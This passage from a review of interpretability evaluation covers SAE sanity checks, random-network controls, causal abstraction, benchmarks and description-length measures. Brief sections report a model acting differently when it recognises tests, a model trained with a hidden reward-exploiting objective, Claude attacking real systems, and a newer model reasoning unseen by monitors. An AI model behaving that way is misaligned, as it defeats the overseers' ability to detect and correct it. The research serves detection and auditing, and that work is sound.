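The ReLU SAE had the most stable latents but left the most variance unexplained. Among the TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improved reconstruction but made the latents less stable. The trade-off isn't fixed, since the JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as the best TopK SAE with more stable latents, although it used more of them at a time. Dictionary size can create a similar trade-off. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries had more latents in common. This may be because they leave out the rarer features that larger dictionaries have room for.

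## Tests on random networks and data with known structure

Most of the scores so far come from trained models whose real features and circuits nobody knows, so researchers can't check a high score against the right answer. Two kinds of control help. In the first, researchers apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. If the score stays high, a high score isn't evidence of learned structure. In the second, they build the data or the network themselves, so they know what the method should find. A useful score should then be high only if the method finds what they built in.

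### Data with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried both kinds of control on SAEs. They first made artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, each a random direction f_i:

x = Σ b_i c_i f_i

Here b_i is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, which matched the data's total number of features and the approximate number active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

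When all features were equally common, TopK sparse autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%.

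The SAEs covered more of the activity than these percentages suggest, because almost all the features they recovered were common ones. With frequencies spread this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations. The version with equal frequencies is stronger evidence against explained variance, because the three SAE types still reconstructed two thirds of the variance with hardly any correct directions.

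Features in the artificial data may also interfere with each other more than features in a real layer do. Random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√n, so k active features add noise of about √(k/n) to the reading of any one feature. This noise is about 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions, and would be about 0.26 for 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

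Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.32. The four SAE types still ranked in the same order on both measures, with TopK first. Explained variance can therefore help compare SAEs even when it badly overstates how many features they have found.

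### Partly frozen SAEs on real models

To test SAEs on language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. The first version had a decoder fixed at random directions. In the second, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire.

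They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict each latent's activity from a short description, and sparse probing by how well the single most relevant latent could identify a concept such as positive sentiment. They tested causal editing by copying latent values from one word to another, for example to change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the language spoken there.

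The frozen versions came close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures combine the best results of different baselines, as the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
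| Decoder within 0.8 of its start | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baseline that matched the trained SAE on editing is only partly random, because its latents can move toward real features. If a latent starts at a random direction r, and f is a real feature perpendicular to r, the latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6f. Its similarity is then 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting direction, but the latents can still learn a great deal about that feature.

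They chose this limit because a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, when its directions had barely moved. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. But even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, about 15 times the typical random value.

The frozen decoder is also a poor control for interpretability and probing, because both depend on when latents fire, which a trained encoder still determines. The frozen encoder is a better control. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, compared with an average of 0.90 for the trained SAE. The frozen encoder scored 0.64 on probing, which is still surprisingly high given that guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to the size of the dictionary, because some of its 73,728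 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The SAE with a fully frozen decoder improved on that baseline by only a quarter as much as the trained SAE. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.49 on editing. The trained SAE of the same type scored 0.53, so the editing test barely distinguished good SAEs from useless ones in that model.

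Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs. These results show that trained SAEs learn something the baselines lack, but a probing score of 0.72 is much less impressive compared with a baseline of 0.64 or 0.69 than with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

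TopK's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen TopK SAEs were also competitive with trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage was an artifact of the simplified data. It could also be real but undetected, if these benchmarks can't show which SAE has recovered more features.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another control randomizes the model and leaves the SAE intact. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained SAEs on the same models before training, and on copies of the trained models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

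Heap and colleagues scored descriptions of the latents with fuzzing, which is like detection except that the language model judges marked tokens rather than whole passages. In many settings, especially in larger models, latents from random and trained transformers had similar scores. In another control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and scores fell to near chance.

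This suggests that the latents were recovering structure from the text. Suppose a token embedding is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where z lists the few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active, so an SAE can still find them. In experiments with small random networks, the nonlinear steps also seemed to make the activity sparser.

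A latent that fires on the word "the" in a random transformer can have a perfectly accurate description, but the description's high score is not evidence of something the model learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many kinds of token activate each latent. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but tended to stay low in random models. Latents in the control with changing embeddings also had high entropy but no accurate descriptions, so high entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract.

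Other comparisons have found clearer differences between trained and random models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores were higher for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not already sparse in the input the way words are.

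### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. For indirect object identification, the algorithm might first record whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then use that record to choose a name. Researchers run the network on two sentences and copy the activity that supposedly holds the record from one run into the other. They then check whether the network gives the same answer the algorithm would give if its record were copied in the same way. The share of cases where the answers match is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

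The record may not be in particular neurons, so researchers train a reversible function φ, called the alignment map, to find it. They convert a layer's activity h to φ(h), swap some entries of φ(h), and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. They usually use a rotation for φ because they assume that features are directions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task if there are no limits on the map φ. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activity at every layer, that each layer can still lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm. The map can then work like a lookup table that matches the inputs involved to activity that produces the required answer.

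In practice, the researchers could fit such maps even to networks that did not solve the task. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification in Pythia models with random weights. For a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations fit well only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for linear features but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

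*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and its consequence that, in a minimal sense, such networks implement every algorithm. It argues that a true claim of this kind may still explain very little. A good explanation should predict what the network does on new inputs, which is unlikely if the mapping has little to do with how the network works. In support of this, Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear map had low accuracy when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another.

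Restricting φ to linear maps does not fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions. Suppose one direction records the gender of a sentence's subject, and another makes the model predict a plural verb when its value is above 0. Sentences about a man are at (−1, −0.5) and sentences about a woman are at (1, −0.5), so the model predicts singular verbs for both. If we copy only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from a woman's sentence into a man's, the man's point moves to (0, 0.5) and the model predicts a plural verb. Gender then seems to control the verb, although the model never uses it that way.

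The same problem affected a more plausible explanation, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for whether to carry a one. The researchers could not find this variable with rotations, but they did with a slightly more flexible linear map. In the two dimensions the map used, one direction separated sums that need a carry from those that don't, and a perpendicular one shifted the answer by ten. Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated.

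### A hypothesis test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making comparison with random networks a routine statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

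To run the test, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized ones, and calculates a score each time. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

Suppose a probe predicts sentiment from a trained model's activity with 85% accuracy. If probes on 20 randomized models all score lower, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. A nonlinear alignment map that scores 100% on the trained network and on all 20 random ones would get p = 1, so the test would correctly not count its score as evidence of learning. In experiments with probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

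The choice of random network determines what the test can show. Randomizing every weight tests whether training matters at all, and randomizing one block tests whether that block matters. A partly trained model is a stricter comparison because it may already have learned simple statistics of the text.

A small p-value doesn't mean that an explanation is right. A random network can't add, so the spurious carry variable in Llama would probably pass the test. The test also couldn't distinguish between the two one-node circuits in the earlier OR gate. *Dead Salmons* describes ruling out false positives of the kind this test catches as a minimal requirement, and treats competing explanations that fit equally well as the deeper problem.

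### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can plant a known circuit in a network by compiling the network from a program. Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns short programs into transformers in which every component has a known function. The resulting weights look very different from those of ordinary models. InterpBench therefore trains new transformers to match the compiled ones when researchers replace activations from one input with those from another. The training also penalizes any contribution from outside the intended circuit.

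*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of these circuits to build AgenticInterpBench, which tests whether language models can explain a circuit after someone has found it. An agent inspects each component, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. The agent then assigns one of five role labels, writes a short description, and states what the whole circuit does. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the benchmark uses the lower grade.

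| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Description quality | Tasks identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The role-label scores overstate the agents' ability. The label counts suggest that all 43 attention heads have one of two roles and all 120 MLP blocks have one of the other three. If so, always guessing the most common role for each type of component would get 64% right, close to Qwen's 67%. Qwen's descriptions and task statements were much worse. For the stronger models, most failures came from incomplete test plans, code errors or hypotheses the models could not settle. Newer models may do better.

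The planted circuits average two components and have at most ten, which makes them far simpler than circuits in ordinary language models. Training also discourages backup components and other contributions from outside the circuit, which are among the main difficulties with real circuits. A high score therefore shows that an agent can explain a small, largely isolated circuit.

To test the agents on an ordinary model, Khan and colleagues gave them a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of its ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Khan and colleagues judged these descriptions against other researchers' analysis of the circuit, rather than against a program the model was known to run. That analysis was already public, so the agents may have reproduced parts of it from their training data.

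## Whether high scores predict practical success

If an explanation captures how a model works, people should be able to use it to detect, predict or change the model's behavior. Most tests of this idea involve sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers can read and adjust individual latents. On most of the tasks below, simpler methods worked better, and the SAEs that reconstructed activations best were often not the most useful.

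### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. The SAEs were of seven types, had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and were trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well with the SAE spliced in |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts which passages activate it |
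| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a concept, such as positive sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a first letter misses some words with that letter |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about a city and leaves others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating gender latents stops a biased classifier from guessing professions by gender |
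| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating one concept's latents damages only that concept's classifier |

Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested dictionaries together, so the smaller ones have to work without the extra latents of the larger ones. In Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs did best on five of the eight measures (probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) when 40 to 200 latents were active. But TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the model's activations better with the same number of active latents.

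Larger dictionaries generally raised loss recovered and interpretability scores, but they also made absorption worse and, for most types of SAE, lowered SCR scores. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause, since ablating a few latents can't remove a concept that the SAE has spread over many.

Reconstruction still predicted quality to some extent. ReLU SAEs scored worst on loss recovered, and also scored worse than every other type on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents were the best at identifying concepts with a single latent.

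Some of the eight measures have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested several of them on artificial data with known features. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, got a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, TPP scores fell during training when the test ablated 50 or more latents. Chanin recommends dropping both measures, which would leave the Matryoshka SAEs ahead on three.

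Chanin also tested whether the measures agreed with each other. The rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka SAEs, so a small gain on one measure barely predicted gains on the others. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets from a study of whether SAEs are useful.

### Classifying text

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activity as input. Each of the 113 tasks was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers. The baselines, which included ordinary logistic regression, used the activity of Gemma-2-9B directly.

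The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

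An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It pooled information from the whole text by taking each latent's highest value, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried pooling, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the baseline pool too, by learning which tokens to attend to, so more than half of the apparent wins depended on a weak baseline.

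SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the text into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it responded mainly to the English words, so an accurate description of the latent would have had to mention the language.

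SAEs that reconstructed better did not reliably produce better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes built on the newer designs were only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks. Among SAEs with the same dictionary size, however, those with more active latents, which usually reconstruct better, did produce better probes.

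These comparisons are demanding for SAEs because a baseline probe can use any direction that fits the labels, while an SAE learns its directions without information about the task. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They chose this task because they expected SAEs to have an advantage, reasoning that a probe with only a few interpretable inputs would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

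An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent could not fit even the training data. SAE probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar requests, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

To see whether the SAE had lost the relevant information, the researchers also trained a linear probe on its reconstructions. This probe scored 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activity for familiar types of prompt and 0.048 lower for new ones. The part of the activity that the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore contained information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss.

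Smith and colleagues suggested that the SAE may have missed or distorted the necessary concepts, or that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts even in a perfect dictionary. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability. The team shifted away from fundamental SAE research because of this result and similar ones from other groups.

Smith and colleagues also showed that an average interpretability score can be high even when the dictionary is useless. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, of which 9,900 each fire on one particular pair of words. The other 100 do nearly all the reconstruction but have no clear meaning. If each word-pair latent scores 1 and each of the others scores 0, the average is 0.99. Suppose also that each word-pair latent fires on one token in 100,000, while each of the others fires on half of all tokens. Weighted by how often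 the latents fire, the average is about 0.002. They recommend reporting the weighted score as well.

### Steering

Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it writes, for example to make it mention the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it.

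A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. If the ratings are a, b and c, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. This matters because stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. The researchers also tested how well each method could detect the concepts in text:

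| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activity on text without the concept from the average on text with it. It needed only 144 labeled examples per concept and beat the SAEs on both tasks.

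Choosing latents with the same labeled examples raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which means many published descriptions had pointed to the wrong latent or were inaccurate. But better detection didn't improve steering, and a classifier that only counted words detected the concepts about as well. A latent can recognize a concept from its typical vocabulary without having much influence on what the model writes.

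It may help to choose latents by their effects instead. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the AxBench ranking and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9B, with labels from Stack Exchange forums. The AxBench result may therefore depend on the concepts tested and on how researchers choose the latents.

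### Where partial explanations helped

Prompting is a natural way to make a model mention a particular topic, but it's less suited to studying behavior that changes when the model suspects a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested.

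This correction used one direction and didn't require explaining how the model does anything else. It only partly solved the problem, so the rate might not be 8% if the model never suspected a test.

SAEs have been more useful for finding problems that researchers weren't looking for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They might never have noticed this using linear probes alone. They corrected the formatting for all the probes, so the linear probe also benefited from a discovery made with the SAE.

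Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent, from an SAE with about a million, fired on many sentences that were labeled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority verdict more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. The researchers first found the mislabeled sentences with the SAE, but logistic regression could also pick them out.

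Audits for hidden objectives are a harder test of this kind of exploration. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the systems that reward models during training. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, using SAEs, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The result supports using SAEs as one tool among several, but it doesn't show that SAEs were necessary.

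None of these successes required explaining most of the model's behavior. The researchers had to find one relevant direction or latent and confirm what it meant by other means. Attribution graphs can be useful in the same way, even though they gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. A high coverage score also doesn't guarantee that such work will succeed, as the lost information about harmful intent showed.

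### Pragmatic and complete interpretability

Nanda and colleagues, who lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind, drew a general lesson from these results. They had moved from "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering" to problems they think matter for the safe development of advanced AI. They now measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests related to a larger goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to that goal. One such task is to correct for a model's awareness of being tested.

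They consider their 2024 work on sparse autoencoders a tactical mistake. They had improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity without knowing how small the error needed to be, or what reducing it further would make possible. They learned far more from tests on practical tasks. They attribute the field's successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models". They don't think ambitious reverse engineering is useless or should stop, and they can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment.

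Supporters of the ambitious approach want to break a network into interpretable components and describe how they interact to produce its behavior. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the pragmatic position, describes this as a slow bet that real understanding will pay off in ways nobody can specify in advance. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post similarly argued that judging research by its expected uses could steer people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

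One latent can be enough to find a hidden objective, but showing that a model has none requires knowing what the unexplained part does. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in 10,000. An explanation that is right about the other 9,999 covers 99.99% of prompts but misses the dangerous behavior. Proxy tasks also miss it if none of them includes such a prompt. This gives proponents of complete reverse engineering a reason to want more than a collection of useful tools, but a high average coverage score wouldn't rule out rare dangerous behavior either.

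Anthropic, long the best-known advocate of the ambitious approach, has since moved toward the pragmatic one. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" but had shifted substantially over the previous year toward work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't reveal in its writing and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, including recent incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems.

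One reason for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes its written reasoning a less reliable way to catch problems. The team therefore considers it more urgent to develop methods that monitor a model's activity directly. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize, at several levels of abstraction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still describes SAEs as a valuable tool. Elsewhere, projects such as OpenMOSS's complete replacement models continue the ambitious approach.

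## Measuring an explanation by its length

An explanation can usually cover more of a model's behavior by becoming longer, and the scores so far measure coverage and size separately. The minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models of a dataset, measures both in bits. If M is an explanation and D is the data it should account for, the best M is the one with the smallest

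L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation and L(D | M) is the number it takes to correct its errors.

### A rule and its exceptions

The network that labels 100 sentences as questions or statements makes a simple example. Ten of the sentences are questions that open with a verb instead of a question word. Someone who already has the sentences wants to know the network's labels. Sending the labels one by one takes 100 bits. The sender could also send a rule and a list of exceptions. Assume that it takes 30 bits to state "questions open with a question word" and 50 bits to state a rule that also includes opening verbs:

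| Message | Bits for the rule | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Question words | 30 | 51 | 81 |
| Question words and opening verbs | 50 | 7 | 57 |

Stating the number of errors takes 7 bits in both of the lower rows. The rule about question words gets ten sentences wrong, and identifying those sentences takes another 44 bits because there are about 2⁴⁴ ways to choose 10 sentences from 100. The clause about verbs therefore adds 20 bits to the rule and removes the 44 bits that identify the errors.

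If only one sentence opened with a verb, identifying it would take just 7 bits, and the shorter rule would give the shorter total message. Minimum description length favors leaving rare behavior out of an explanation unless it takes few bits to describe or the data contain many examples of it. The result also depends on the language the message is written in. In a language with no word for "verb", the longer rule would have to list the verbs, which could add more bits than the rule saves.

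### Choosing a dictionary by its bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then the active latents for each token. They fix the largest acceptable reconstruction error in advance and compare only SAEs that meet it, so the bits for errors drop out of the comparison. If k latents are active, the dictionary has D latents, and each value takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

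k × (B + log₂ D)

The term log₂ D is the cost of stating which latent is active. With 7 bits per value, the formula gives these costs for one layer of GPT-2:

| Code | Numbers sent | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's 768 original values | 768 | 5,376 |
| An SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 2,006 |

The first code needs no log₂ D term because it always sends every value. For the last row, the paper gives 13,993 bits, which comes from multiplying two terms that its formula adds. The SAE is the shortest either way, but the comparison favors it because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact.

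A description can be long because the code is dense and includes too many values, or because the code is very sparse and each index takes many bits. Doubling this SAE's dictionary would add one bit per active latent, so it would shorten the total description only if each token then needed about three fewer active latents. Ordinary SAE training has no such threshold and rewards any reduction in the number of active latents.

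The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, which are negligible per token when the text is long enough. At 7 bits per value, the 25,000-latent decoder takes 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But leaving it out is safe only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data. By the formula, a lookup table with a separate latent for each of the billion tokens would need 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE. Including its decoder adds 5,376 bits per token, which makes its description longer than the SAE's.

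Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error, rounded the latents' values to about 5 bits, and calculated each SAE's description length. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small spots, and very wide ones learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not run the same search on a language model.

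### When splitting a latent saves bits

Description length also gives a rule for when a combined latent is worthwhile. Take an SAE that can represent blue squares either with separate latents for "blue" and "square", or with three latents that never fire together, for "blue square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue". The second dictionary always has fewer active latents on average. But a latent that fires with probability p costs

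H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input, and the sender has to pay this for every latent. If 10% of inputs are blue and 10% are square, the totals are:

| Inputs that are blue squares | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (color and shape are unrelated) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 8% (they usually occur together) | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

When color and shape are unrelated, the extra latent isn't worth its cost. When they usually occur together, it is.

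This preference depends on coding each latent separately. A code could instead take into account that blue things are often square. It would then need the same number of bits with either dictionary, 0.938 in the first case and 0.680 in the second, because both dictionaries represent the same four possibilities. Description length would no longer be a reason to prefer one over the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding by arguing that people need to understand each latent without checking all the others. This requirement is reasonable, but it comes from their view of interpretability rather than from the minimum description length principle.

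They also suggest relaxing it for nested categories. All birds are animals, so a sender could transmit "bird" only when "animal" is active. This description is shorter than one with separate latents for birds and for other animals, even though more latents are active. The best dictionary therefore depends on which codes the researcher allows, as well as on the error tolerance and the precision of the values.

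### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured length by how much calculation it takes to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy. They asked whether understanding the model makes the proof shorter.

The Max-of-4 task is to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each of the 151 transformers trained on it had a different random seed and one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP block. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number's value, and the head copies what it attends to.

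Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation's result never exceeds a model's true accuracy, whatever the model's weights. Running the calculation on a particular model therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for that model's accuracy. The researchers measured the proof's length by the number of operations in this run.

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. A second strategy, the cubic proof, checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. This is enough for a one-layer transformer without MLP blocks because attention takes a weighted average. For example, a model that is right on (5, 5, 40, 12), (9, 9, 40, 12) and a few similar sequences must also be right on (5, 9, 40, 12). If the model fails one of these checks, the proof counts every sequence that relies on that check as an error, even if the model gets some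 of them right.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so a single worst-case check can cover all of them. Gross and colleagues tried 100 versions of this strategy, for a total of 102. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

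| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, cruder version | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |

The cruder version finds the worst case for two effects separately, even when both depend on the same number, so it can use two different values for that number at once. The better version reduces this error by calculating one effect together with the average of the other. This doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

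### Unexplained dimensions

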